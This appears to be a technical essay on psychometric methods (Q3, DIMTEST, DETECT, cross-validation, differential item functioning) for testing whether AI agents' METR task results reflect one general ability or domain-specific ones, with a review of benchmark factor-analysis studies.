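$$r_{ij} = y_{ij} - \hat p_{ij}, \qquad Q_{3,ik} = \operatorname{corr}_j(r_{ij},\, r_{kj})$$

Suppose the model predicts that B and D each have a 23% chance on a one-hour security task, but D's true chance is 50%. D's residuals will average +0.27 on such tasks. If other agents also have strengths or weaknesses in security, agents that do better than predicted on one security task will tend to do better than predicted on others, so Q3 will be positive for pairs of security tasks.

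If one ability is enough, the expected value of Q3 is about −1/(*n* − 1) for *n* tasks, according to a guideline of Yen's that *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography* applies to a survey. That is negligible for 228 tasks but −0.33 for four domain scores. Published cut-offs for a suspicious value range from 0.1 to 0.7, and Christensen and colleagues found little justification for any of them. They simulated 204 combinations of test length, sample size and other conditions, 10,000 times each, always with a single ability. The largest Q3 that arose by chance grew with the number of items and shrank with the number of people. They recommend subtracting the average Q3 from the largest and simulating a cut-off for that difference from the model fitted to each data set. In a worked example from the University of Copenhagen, the largest Q3 is 0.39, which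 is 0.47 above the average and well over the example's threshold of 0.2 for evidence of dependence.

The 0.2 cutoff would be useless for METR's data, because the 228 tasks form 25,878 pairs, and with 26 agents the largest correlation would be about 0.7 by chance alone. A better statistic is the average Q3 for pairs within a domain minus the average for pairs from different domains, leaving out pairs from the same task family. The analyst can then simulate results from the fitted one-ability model many times and count how often the simulated difference is at least as large as the real one.

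Q3 can also make a shared domain shift look like a second ability if human time stands in for difficulty. Suppose one-hour security tasks are as hard for every agent as four-hour tasks usually are. An agent with a one-hour horizon then has a 23% chance of success where the model predicts 50%, so its residuals average −0.27. An agent with a one-minute horizon would almost always fail even without the shift, so its residuals average −0.02. All security tasks of this length show the same pattern across agents, so their residuals correlate, although no agent has a particular strength or weakness in security. The analyst has to estimate the shifts, or each task's difficulty, before computing Q3.

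### DIMTEST and DETECT

DIMTEST compares agents with similar scores, so it doesn't need a formula for the chance of success. The analyst splits the tasks into an assessment set, which might need a second ability, and a partitioning set, which is used to match agents. In METR's suite, the assessment set could be the security tasks and the partitioning set all the others. If one ability explains success on every task, then among agents with the same score on the partitioning set, success on one security task should be unrelated to success on another. DIMTEST adds up the covariances between assessment tasks within these groups of agents, and a total well above what chance would produce is evidence of a second ability.

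If B and D were matched, their chances of success on one-hour security tasks would still be 23% and 50%. Within the pair, the covariance between two such tasks would be about 0.018, the square of half the difference between those chances. A shift that made security tasks equally harder for both would not add to this covariance, which is an advantage over Q3.

The test depends heavily on how the tasks are divided into two sets. Ellis, van der Ark and Sijtsma (2025), in *An Overall Test of Pairwise Mean Conditional Covariances in IRT*, quote the finding that DIMTEST has good power when the two sets are well chosen but almost none when both are random samples of items. METR's domain labels offer a natural way to divide the tasks, if the labels are accurate. Matching agents by score is harder, because the 26 agents are spread over nearly 12 doublings of time horizon and few have equal scores.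 Grouping agents over a wider range of scores mixes different levels of overall ability, which by itself produces positive covariances.

DETECT needs no division in advance. It searches for the grouping of tasks that maximises

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<k} \sigma_{ik}\operatorname{Cov}(y_i, y_k \mid \theta)$$

where *n* is the number of tasks and σ is +1 for two tasks in the same group and −1 otherwise. With two abilities, tasks that rely on the same one covary positively among agents of equal overall ability, and tasks that rely on different ones covary negatively. The right grouping makes both kinds of pair add to *D*. On the usual scale, which multiplies covariances by 100, a maximum below 0.1 indicates essentially one dimension and a maximum above 1 indicates sizable multidimensionality, according to Seo, Choi and Huh (2017), in *Usefulness of the DETECT program for assessing the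 internal structure of dimensionality*.

Seo and colleagues simulated 40-item tests with two or four abilities. With only 100 test-takers, no guessing and two abilities correlated at 0.7, DETECT found 2.1 groups on average, close to the true number. None of their simulations had just one ability, so the results don't show how often DETECT would split a test that measures only one. A search over groupings can always find some pattern in noise, and *D* exceeded 0.1 in every condition.

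Ellis and colleagues got the opposite result when they put all items in one group and used *D* to test for a single ability. The test never rejected a single ability, even in data simulated with two unrelated abilities and 1,000 test-takers. They call this puzzling and suspect that something may be wrong with the result. A likely explanation is that the covariances cancel, since with one group *D* adds the positive ones within each ability to the negative ones between abilities. DETECT is better for suggesting which tasks belong together than for deciding whether one ability is enough.

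### Predicting held-out results

Another approach is to fit models with one and with several abilities to part of the data and compare their predictions for the rest. The usual measure is log loss, the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.69. The comparison has to use held-out data because an extra ability always improves the fit to the data used for fitting. The AIC and BIC avoid splitting the data by penalizing each parameter instead, but their usual forms assume that results are independent, and repeated runs of one agent on one task are not.

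The test also needs a good one-ability model, because a weak one exaggerates the benefit of adding a second ability. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, fitted models with one to ten dimensions to data on how 81 language models handled 398 harmful requests. Going from one dimension to two cut the held-out log loss from 0.470 to 0.287. But a one-dimensional model with a minimum success rate for each item scored 0.322, and a simpler one with the same slope for every item scored 0.330. Most of the apparent gain from a second dimension was therefore due to the poor fit of the original one-dimensional model, though some of the gain remained.

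Which data to hold out depends on the question. If the analyst hides one of an agent's six or so runs on a task, the model can predict that run's result from the others. The table lists the main options.

| Held out | Related results the model still has | What a win for several abilities would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Single runs | The agent's other runs on the same task | Agents have stable quirks on particular tasks |
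| All of an agent's runs on a task | Its runs on other tasks in the same task family | Quirks extend to similar tasks, perhaps only near-duplicates |
| Whole task families | The agent's runs on other task families in the domain | Strengths carry over within a domain |
| A whole domain | The agent's results in the other domains | The agent's profile elsewhere helps to predict this domain |
| Some agents' results in a domain | Their results elsewhere, and other agents' results in the domain | Relations between domains carry over to other agents |

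Hiding whole task families tests most directly whether abilities differ by domain. If D's record on some security task families predicts its success on hidden ones better than its overall record does, D's strength extends across security rather than being limited to a few tasks. The hidden tasks have no agent results, so both models must estimate their difficulty from how long humans take and an adjustment for each domain that is the same for all agents. Unless both models include this adjustment, the larger one could predict better just by correcting for how hard a domain is for every agent.

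Hiding a whole domain is a limited test of whether that domain needs its own ability. A strength that exists only in security doesn't affect results in other domains, so no model could predict it from them. Zhu, who predicted each benchmark from the eleven others, notes that the method needs related benchmarks among those that remain. If models with one ability and with several predicted the hidden security results equally well, that would be weak evidence against a separate security ability.

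To test whether a pattern extends to other agents, the analyst can hide only some of an agent's scores, because the rest are needed to estimate its abilities. *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization* (2009) describes hiding a block where some rows and some columns of a table meet, such as several agents' scores in security. If the other agents are half as far from the average in security as in software, a one-ability model predicts that an agent two doublings above average in software is one doubling above average in security. Models with several abilities combine several of the visible scores. The hidden block should contain all the agents from one model family, such as Claude, or the statistical model may learn from closely related agents what it is supposed to predict.

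A one-ability model can predict best even when agents have two abilities, because the second may be strong enough to detect but too weak to improve the estimates. Owen and Wang (2015) included such factors in their simulations in *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis*. The model that predicts best can also have more factors than parallel analysis keeps. In data where parallel analysis kept only one factor, Zhu found that several factors predicted held-out scores better than a single index under the methods that predicted best.

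### The calendar problem

Newer agents tend to be better at everything, which makes scores in different domains correlate even if nothing else connects them. Suppose an agent's score in each of four domains is the sum of a shared trend that depends only on its release date, with variance 4, and independent noise with variance 1. Each score has variance 5 and any two have covariance 4, so every correlation is 4/5 = 0.8. As calculated above, the first component explains 85% of the variance.

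If the scores are log horizons measured in doublings, a trend variance of 4 is about what agents released evenly over four years would have with a doubling time of seven months. The "noise" could be real skill that developers built separately in each domain. Two agents released on the same day would typically differ by 1.4 doublings in software, a factor of 2.7, but this difference would not help predict which was better at security. The error in predicting an agent's security horizon would have a standard deviation of 1.3 doublings using its software horizon, but only 1 using its release date alone.

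Parallel analysis doesn't prevent this problem, because the random tables it uses for comparison have no trend. The problem can occur even without a common trend. In *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026), three components seemed to explain 38% of the variance in 100 unrelated series, some of which drifted over time. More observations made the problem worse.

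The obvious remedy is to adjust for date by regressing each domain's scores on release date and repeating the test on the residuals. The table compares the example with a second case, where agents also differ in a general ability that is unrelated to date and has variance 1 in every domain.

| What links the domains | Correlation | First component | Correlation after adjustment | First component after adjustment |
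|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date only | 0.80 | 85% | 0 | 25% |
| Date and a general ability | 0.83 | 87.5% | 0.50 | 62.5% |

The raw scores hardly distinguish the two cases, but the adjusted ones do. (The 25% is what four unrelated scores give in a large sample. In a small one, chance raises it.)

The objection to date adjustment is that it removes real progress. Release date doesn't itself affect an agent, but it stands in for better data, algorithms and training. If these raise one general ability that helps in every domain, the "date trend" in the first row of the table is that ability, and adjustment would remove it and make success in different domains look unrelated. Zhu accepts this and describes the adjusted result as what benchmarks measure beyond what release date already shows. No analysis of these scores can distinguish one ability that grows over time from four that grow together.

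The two explanations make different predictions about agents released at about the same time. If there is a general ability, a developer's large model and its small, cheap one from the same month should differ in every domain. But this comparison raises a similar question about size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in language models' scores is largely a proxy for the number of parameters. Size is a cause of ability, like better training, so removing its effect tests only whether models of the same size and date still differ in general ability.

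Adjusting for release date with a straight line doesn't fully remove a trend that speeds up, and the remaining curvature, shared across domains, would look like a general ability. If agents began improving quickly at security later than at software, the difference in timing could look like a second ability, even if all agents released on the same day had the same profile.

### False factors from task length

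A test can find too many abilities as well as too few. Suppose 90% of agents pass each of three short software tasks, 10% pass each of three long machine learning tasks, and a single ability determines every result. Any agent that passes a long task then also passes all the short ones, and the tasks within each domain correlate perfectly. But a short and a long task can correlate at no more than 0.11, because most agents that pass the short one fail the long one.

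The eigenvalues are 3.33, 2.67 and four zeros. Parallel analysis would keep two dimensions, and an analyst who saw the domain labels would call them software and machine learning ability. Psychometricians call such dimensions difficulty factors. They are a particular risk in METR's suite because its domains cover different ranges of human completion time.

One remedy is tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how strongly two tasks' results would correlate if they were continuous instead of pass or fail. These become unstable when almost everyone gets the same result on a task. In *Psychometric Evaluation of the Turkish Version of the Induction Compliance Checklist*, one item on which nearly everyone got the same result made parallel analysis unreliable. The factors in the initial three-factor solution would have been driven mostly by the rarest items, and the researchers kept one factor.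 Stewart and colleagues instead generated the random comparison tables with the same pass rates as the real items. This makes the cut-off more realistic but doesn't remove difficulty factors, since the random items are still unrelated to one another.

Fitting an IRT model directly is safer because it allows for the difference in difficulty, but the model's curve relating success to human time still has to be the right shape. If success falls more slowly than the model assumes over some range of human times, tasks in that range will have similar residuals, and a domain with most of its tasks there will seem to need its own ability. A simple check is to compare security and software tasks of similar length.

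### What a few dozen agents can show

The simulations behind these methods mostly involve far more test-takers than there are agents. *Searching for G* says that parallel analysis has trouble recovering the true number of dimensions with fewer than 500 test-takers. The smallest samples that Christensen and colleagues simulated had 200, and Seo and colleagues' smallest had 100. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) warn in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* that many model-based procedures can become unstable with 50 language models and 200 items. Nguyen and Fithian had 26 models.

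These 26 are also not independent. Stewart and colleagues note that models from one developer share training methods, which may exaggerate differences between developers. Five Claude agents with the same unusual strength are closer to one observation than to five. The 26 aren't a random sample either. Kearns points out that developers may release only models that do well in their own tests, and that the population changes quickly. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that language models don't meet the assumptions of factor analysis at all.

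Many of the tasks provide little evidence. If every agent passes a task, or every agent fails it, its results can't correlate with results on other tasks. Even a task with mixed results may provide almost no information about the best agents. With a slope of 0.6, a 30-minute task provides 30% as much information about an agent with an eight-hour horizon as an eight-hour task does, and a one-minute task provides 2%. A recent agent's profile therefore depends mainly on the longest tasks, which are few and unevenly spread across domains.

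A rough calculation shows how large agent-by-domain effects must be for a test to detect them. METR's intervals of about a factor of two either way imply a standard error of half a doubling for an overall horizon, so a domain with a quarter of the tasks would have a standard error of about one doubling. Suppose these errors are independent and of known size, and the test covers 26 agents and four domains. If there are no agent-by-domain effects, the variance left after removing overall abilities and shared shifts averages 1 and exceeds 1.28 only 5% of the time. The variance would exceed that threshold 80% of the time if the standard deviation of the effects, τ, were about 0.7 doublings. If shared lineage reduces the 26 agents to the equivalent of 13, τ would have to be about 0.9 for the same chance of detection.

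A null result would make large and widespread effects unlikely, but it could not show that agents have only one ability. With τ at 0.7, two agents of equal overall ability would typically differ by a factor of two in any one domain. Abilities in different domains would still correlate at about 0.95 if overall ability had a standard deviation of three doublings. The simulation for Humanity's Last Exam also could not rule out abilities this closely correlated.

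Rare strengths are even harder to detect. If D were the only one of the 26 agents with an unusual profile, its two-doubling advantage in security would add about 3 to a sum of squares that averages 75 by chance, so a test across all agents would almost certainly miss it.

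## Differential item functioning by task domain

A strength that only one of 26 agents has is almost impossible to detect. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis pools the results of related agents, which makes a strength they share easier to find. A task shows DIF if it is easier for one group of test-takers than for another group of equal ability. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, call DIF analysis a standard way to check school tests for fairness, where the groups might be girls and boys. Here the groups could be the agents of two developers, or agents with and without heavy training on security tasks. The analyst then checks whether the tasks that favour one group cluster in a task domain.

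A group can have a higher average score without any DIF. Stewart and colleagues found that closed language models averaged 0.776 on their set of harmful requests and open models averaged 0.507, but no request showed DIF between closed and open models with the same overall score.

In the formula with agent-by-domain effects, DIF by domain replaces each agent's own effect with one for its group *g*:

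$$\operatorname{logit} p_{ij} = \beta(\theta_j - x_i - \delta_d + \gamma_{gd})$$

The group effect γ is roughly the average of its members' individual effects. With two groups and four domains, there are only three such effects to estimate, compared with 75 for individual agents. But strengths that vary within a group mostly average out. If agent D, which has a two-doubling advantage in security, belonged to a group of eight and the other seven had no advantage there, γ would be only 0.25 doublings.

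### Humans and agents as the two groups

A domain shift shared by all agents is also DIF, but between humans and agents. Measured by human time, a one-hour security task and a one-hour software task are equally hard for people. A shift in security makes the security task harder or easier for every agent by the same amount, so comparing two groups of agents shows no DIF.

In *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019) found items that ranked very differently in difficulty for people and for neural networks. One was a review that people found very hard to classify, possibly because its wording was fairly neutral. It was easier for the networks, perhaps because a few of its words were typical of negative reviews.

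The size of the shift depends on which people METR timed. If its security professionals were twice as fast relative to their field as its programmers were relative to theirs, the human times for security tasks would be halved, and so would every agent's security horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which fits horizons to mathematical programming puzzles, also warns that its results depend on the human baseline. Comparing two groups of agents avoids this problem, because both groups face the same tasks with the same human times.

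### The Mantel–Haenszel test

The Mantel–Haenszel test compares two groups within bands of similar ability. Suppose that in one band the agents in group A pass a security task in 30 of 40 runs, and those in group B pass it in 20 of 40. The odds of success are 3 to 1 for A and 1 to 1 for B, so the odds ratio is 3. With several bands, the test combines them into one ratio:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_k A^+_k B^-_k / N_k}{\sum_k A^-_k B^+_k / N_k}$$

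Here *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are group A's successes and failures in band *k*, *B*⁺ and *B*⁻ are group B's, and *N* is the total number of runs in the band.

The bands keep a difference in overall ability from looking like DIF. Suppose strong agents pass a task 80% of the time and weak agents 20%, in both groups. Group A has 30 runs from strong agents and 10 from weak ones, and group B has the reverse. Without bands, A passes 26 of 40 runs and B passes 14 of 40, an odds ratio of 3.4. Comparing the groups within each band gives an odds ratio of exactly 1.

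Testing organisations usually convert the ratio to the delta scale of the Educational Testing Service (ETS):

$$D = -2.35 \ln \alpha$$

An odds ratio of 3 gives −2.6, where the minus sign means that the task favours A, the reference group. In the usual categories, given by Maeda and Lu, an absolute value below 1 is negligible, and one of 1.5 or more is large if it is also significantly greater than 1. The example is well above 1.5 in absolute value, but its standard error is about 1.1 even if all 80 runs are independent, so it is not significantly greater than 1 and counts as intermediate.

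With METR's slope of 0.6, an odds ratio of 3 corresponds to a difference of 1.8 doublings in horizon, and the threshold for large DIF corresponds to 1.1 doublings, or about a factor of two.

But repeated runs are not independent test-takers. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected under independence. In the extreme case, the 40 runs in each group come from eight agents with five runs each, and an agent's runs always have the same outcome. Six of the eight agents in A then pass the task, and four of the eight in B. The odds ratio is still 3, but the standard error on the delta scale rises from 1.1 to 2.5, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

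Maeda and Lu say that DIF analysis needs hundreds or even thousands of test-takers per group for each item. METR's data fall far short of that. Testing METR's 228 tasks one at a time would also produce about 11 false positives at the usual 5% level. To limit false positives, Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 data sets without DIF, recorded the largest test statistic in each, and flagged an item only if its statistic exceeded 95% of those maxima. A cut-off this strict would miss most real effects in a sample as small as METR's, so tests of METR's data have to pool tasks as well as agents.

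### Regression and bundles of tasks

Logistic regression can test for DIF without dividing agents into bands, which helps when few have similar ability. For one task, the model is

$$\operatorname{logit} p_j = b_0 + b_1\theta_j + b_2G_j + b_3\theta_jG_j$$

where *G* is 1 for agents in group A and 0 for those in B. If *b*₂ is positive and *b*₃ is zero, the task favours A by the same amount at every level of ability, which psychometricians call uniform DIF. If *b*₃ is not zero, the advantage grows or shrinks with ability.

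Small samples can make the estimates meaningless. If every agent in A passes a task and every agent in B fails it, the best-fitting *b*₂ is infinite. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) reports a log-odds difference of 76.6 on one exam question, an odds ratio of about 10³³. The groups in that study were the stronger and weaker halves of the class, so the regression had to separate the effect of ability from the effect of a group defined by ability. An analyst should form groups from other information, such as who developed the agent. Stewart and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the estimates finite.

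A high loading in one domain can also be mistaken for DIF. If horizons grow 1.5 times as fast in security as in software, a group that is one doubling ahead in software will be 1.5 doublings ahead in security. A regression that gives ability the same weight in both domains would treat the extra half doubling as an advantage specific to security, even though a single ability explains both leads. The regression therefore has to let the weight of ability vary by domain.

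An analyst can pool tasks by testing a whole bundle at once, such as all the security tasks. SIBTEST (simultaneous item bias test) matches test-takers on the other tasks, finds the difference between the groups' average bundle scores at each matching score, and averages these differences. Suppose agents in group A pass 5.5 of ten security tasks on average, and equally able agents in group B pass 4. The difference is 15 percentage points per task. With eight agents in each group, the standard error for a single task is about 25 points, so a difference of this size on one task would not be statistically significant. The standard error for the average of ten tasks is about 8 points if the results on different tasks are independent, which makes the difference close to significant. Pooling reduces the standard error less if individual agents within a group are especially strong or weak at security,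 because that affects their results on all ten tasks.

SIBTEST also corrects for error in the matching score. When two agents have the same score, the one from the stronger group probably has the higher true ability, because its score is more likely to be too low. If ability has a standard deviation of one doubling within each group, the score's error has a standard deviation of half a doubling, and the groups' averages are one doubling apart, then agents with the same score differ in true ability by an average of 0.2 doublings between the groups.

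A simpler way to look for clustering is to count the flagged items in each domain. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* compares three model families with 319 Llama models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The Mantel–Haenszel test flagged 43% of the questions as having intermediate or large DIF for Mixtral, 45% for Solar and 30% for Yi. The flagged share was 7.2 to 7.5 percentage points higher in science and mathematics than in other subjects. But these counts don't show which model family each question favours. If half of the flagged science questions favour Mixtral and half favour Llama, neither family is better at science, and a bundle test would show this because the opposite effects would cancel.

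### What to match on

All these tests assume the analyst can measure overall ability correctly. If agents have several abilities, an overall score mixes them, and matching agents on that score distorts the result. Suppose group A is two doublings better than group B in security and equal in every other domain. The table shows how large the differences appear if the overall score is an average across domains, weighted by each domain's share of tasks.

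| Score used for matching | A's apparent advantage in security | A's apparent advantage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, a quarter of them security | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| All tasks, half of them security | +1 | −1 |
| Only tasks outside security | +2 | 0 |
| Only security tasks | 0 | −2 |

When the score includes all tasks, A seems worse at software than B, although they are equal. Only the gap between the two columns is the same in every row. The tests can therefore detect that the groups' profiles differ, but they can't identify the domain where the difference lies unless the analyst decides which tasks to treat as neutral.

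Psychometricians call the neutral tasks anchors. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) used anchors to compare translated benchmarks, with about 100 language models answering the same questions in up to 11 languages. The anchors were the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. The study used them to put the English and translated versions on one scale, then tested the remaining questions for shifts in difficulty. The shifts were concentrated in particular questions rather than spread evenly across a language. This method can't detect a change that makes every question harder by the same amount, because the anchors shift too.

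If no one knows in advance which tasks are neutral, the analyst can search for them by purification. The analyst starts with all tasks as anchors, removes those that show DIF, estimates ability again from the rest and repeats the test. This works if most tasks are free of DIF. In the table's second row, half the tasks are security tasks, so neither group is a majority and purification has no clear set of anchors to keep. METR's suite is skewed toward software engineering and machine learning, so purification would probably keep those tasks as anchors and flag the security tasks. In a suite made up mostly of security tasks, it would keep the security tasks and flag the others.

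Another remedy is to match agents separately within each domain, but this can remove the effect the analyst is looking for. When Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models on one overall refusal score, 13 of 398 requests showed DIF. When they matched separately for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, only one request did. They note that the overall score may have mixed several behaviours, or that matching on the narrower scores may have removed real differences between the developers. The table's last row illustrates the second possibility, because matching on security ability makes A's advantage in security zero by construction. Matching within a domain can find unusual tasks in it, but it can't show whether success in the domain depends on a separate ability.

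### Bias or a second ability

Psychometricians disagree about what DIF means. Some see it as a sign of bias, because the item partly measures something the test should not, and think the item should be revised or removed. Others think the item may measure a legitimate part of the subject in which the groups differ. Maeda and Lu's results favour the second view, at least for the tests they studied. They trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 school test items in English and mathematics. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to small subdomains that the tests covered on purpose. They suggest this may explain why experts who review flagged items often can't find anything wrong with them.

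For time horizons, whether to remove tasks that show DIF depends on its cause. If one developer's agents are better at finding security flaws, removing the tasks that show this would make a single ability fit better only by hiding a real difference. But agents could also differ on security tasks for reasons other than skill, such as one developer having trained on METR's public tasks or its models refusing some security requests. A real difference in skill should also appear on tasks that METR has kept private, and transcripts would reveal refusals. Whatever the cause, the overall horizon would still give wrong predictions of how often these agents succeed at security tasks.

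### DIF and close rankings

If DIF is common, the choice of items could decide which of two similar models ranks higher. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) tests this on five question-answering benchmarks, with 1,823 to 5,000 openly released language models on each. It compares the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral (including Mixtral) and Phi families.

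Many of these models are variants uploaded by outside developers, so the researchers split the uploaders in half. They used one group's models to identify the items with the least DIF, over three rounds of purification, and kept half of the items in each subject and level of easiness. Then they ranked the other group's models on those items alone, and repeated the process with the groups swapped. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random sets of items with the same size and mix. The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the full benchmark and the low-DIF items. It also shows how often two models from different families swapped places when their full scores were within one percentage point of each other.

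| Benchmark | Rank correlation | Swaps on low-DIF items | Swaps on random items | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.92 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.92 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 0.93 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 0.95 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 0.90 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

Removing items with DIF barely changed the overall rankings, but it reversed many close comparisons in four of the five benchmarks. Differences between model families do not explain all of the excess over random items, because close pairs within one family also swapped about 10 points more often in those four benchmarks. A different method of adjusting for ability gave a smaller excess, of 7.5 to 23.1 points. No model family gained on every benchmark, so the items did not consistently favour one family.

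Zheng and Yang also ran something close to a bundle test on the three benchmarks with several subjects. Using models from half of the uploaders, they picked the two subjects or task types that most favoured each model family and the two that least favoured it. In models from the other half, the effect had the same sign in 58 of 60 checks. The DIF therefore clusters by subject and recurs in models from other uploaders, though many of those models derive from the same few base models. Item content does not obviously explain this pattern. Two language models labelled 250 high-DIF items and 250 similar items for ten features, such as quantitative reasoning, without being told which items had high DIF. None of the features was reliably more common in the high-DIF items.

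Zheng and Yang matched models on 8 to 128 dimensions, chosen by how well they predicted held-out answers, so their DIF is what remained after allowing for many abilities. This makes their results less direct evidence about a single ability than if they had matched on one. The choice of so many dimensions is evidence against a single ability on these benchmarks, although some dimensions may only correct for the fitted curve's inexact shape.

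Much of the design would not carry over to METR's data. It needs thousands of models from many uploaders, while METR has tested a few dozen agents from a handful of developers. Keeping half of the 14,042 questions leaves about 7,000, but keeping half of METR's 228 tasks would leave few long ones. The benchmarks also consist of short questions, mostly with fixed answers, so they don't show whether model families differ on tasks that take hours of independent work.

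### A DIF analysis of METR's runs

No one seems to have published an analysis of differential item functioning by domain for agent tasks. The closest work is *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026), which fits item response models to public results on two benchmarks of coding and terminal tasks. It estimates how much of an agent's ability comes from the language model and how much from the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and prompts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the combination of the two for 5%. These figures come from the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects. In the full set, 93 of 111 models appeared in only one scaffold.

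If each developer's models run in a different scaffold, a DIF analysis that groups models by developer cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the scaffolds. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Have Converged* that the same model's scores varied by up to 29.8 percentage points across scaffolds. A scaffold that helps equally in every domain changes only overall ability, but one with especially good security tools would produce DIF in security.

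METR's public data would allow a first attempt. The table that Nguyen and Fithian analyse has a row for each run, with the AI model, the task, the result and the human time, but not the task's domain. An analysis could go as follows:

1. Assign every task family to a domain from its description, before looking at any agent's results. Set aside tasks that clearly mix domains, and the SWAA tasks, which are too short to say much about recent agents.
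2. Form groups by developer, or by training emphasis where it is known, and use only runs with the same or very similar scaffolds.
3. Keep only agents whose overall abilities overlap. If every agent in one group is newer and stronger than every agent in the other, no comparison at equal ability is possible.
4. To test a domain, estimate each agent's ability from the other domains, using tasks of similar length where possible.
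5. Fit the formula with the group effect γ, a shared shift for each domain, and a weight for ability that can vary by domain. Add random effects for each agent in each domain and in each task family, so that one exceptional agent or a set of near-duplicate tasks doesn't look like a strength of the whole group.
6. Simulate results from the same model with γ set to zero, and count how often chance gives an effect as large as the real one.
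7. Repeat the test with each domain in turn, and separately on two halves of the task families. A strength that extends across a domain should appear in both halves.

The fifth step matters most for agents that seem to have unusual profiles. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's success on METR's machine learning research problems would count as a group difference only if other Claude agents also did better on them than their overall ability predicts.

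Even this analysis could detect only large effects. Suppose each group has eight agents, and an agent's relative strength in a domain has a standard error of one doubling, as estimated above for a domain with a quarter of the tasks. The difference between the groups then has a standard error of half a doubling. For an 80% chance of detection, the difference would have to be about 1.4 doublings, or a factor of 2.6 in horizon. If agents within a group also differed from one another by 0.7 doublings, the difference between groups would have to be about 1.7 doublings, or a factor of more than three. A null result would also not rule out strengths that both groups share.

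Terminal-Bench 2.0, the second benchmark in Bulut's study, might be better to start with. Its 89 tasks range from compiling software to breaking codes. Most runs made five attempts at each task, and 33 of the 143 runs used the same reference scaffold. The Mantel–Haenszel test doesn't need human times, so the analyst would only have to label the tasks by domain. But dividing 89 tasks among several domains leaves few in each, and the 33 runs with the same scaffold are not many more than METR's 26 models. Bulut cites a warning that estimates of item difficulty are poor with only 30 test-takers.

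## What tests on benchmark scores have found

Researchers have far more benchmark scores than records of agents' runs. Public leaderboards and developers' reports cover hundreds or thousands of language models, which is enough for component and factor methods, whereas the 26 models with METR results are barely enough. Each score is an average over a whole benchmark, often hundreds of questions or tasks. Most of these benchmarks ask for a single answer to a question, but a growing number are agentic, meaning the model uses tools over many steps.

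### Early studies

The early studies found different numbers of abilities. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and identified three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and core language modelling (predicting the next words of a text). The factors explained 82% of the variance, and the correlations between them ranged from 0.22 to 0.51.

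Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models' scores on 12 tests. Kearns recounts that they first tried to group the tests by abilities known from human psychology, but could not get an acceptable fit. They settled on a general factor that explained 66% of the variance and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) summarised 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks with three principal components, which captured 97% of the variance. The largest captured about 80%.

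The studies disagree partly because they used different rules for when to stop adding dimensions. Burnell and colleagues used a method that balances fit against simplicity, while Ruan and colleagues kept the number of components that best predicted other tasks. If Ruan and colleagues standardised the scores, their second and third components together had only as much variance as 1.2 benchmarks. Parallel analysis, which compares each component with those from random data, would then have kept only one. Zhu cites a 2026 study by Maimon and colleagues that used the Kaiser rule, which tends to keep too many factors, and found eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

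The results also depend on the choice of models and tasks. Burnell and colleagues studied models from 2020 to early 2023, only some of which developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuned models tended to do better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on language modelling (−0.50). A training choice that raises some scores and lowers others can create a separate factor by itself. None of the 12 benchmarks in Zhu's data tests next-word prediction, so this factor could not appear there. Burnell and colleagues' three-factor model also fit poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70 against a usual minimum of 0.90, though this is hardly surprising with 29 language models.

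### One large component

Studies of recent models mostly find one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores for 156 models on 10 benchmarks from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance. In July 2026, Zhu used the same leaderboard to study 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The first component explained 79% of the variance, and the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. The two results are not independent because they share a data source.

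Four of Zhu's 12 benchmarks test agentic or paid professional work. They are GDPval (in which judges compare the quality of professional work), a version of Terminal-Bench, and two customer-service benchmarks, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. Scores on these four correlated with scores on the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another.

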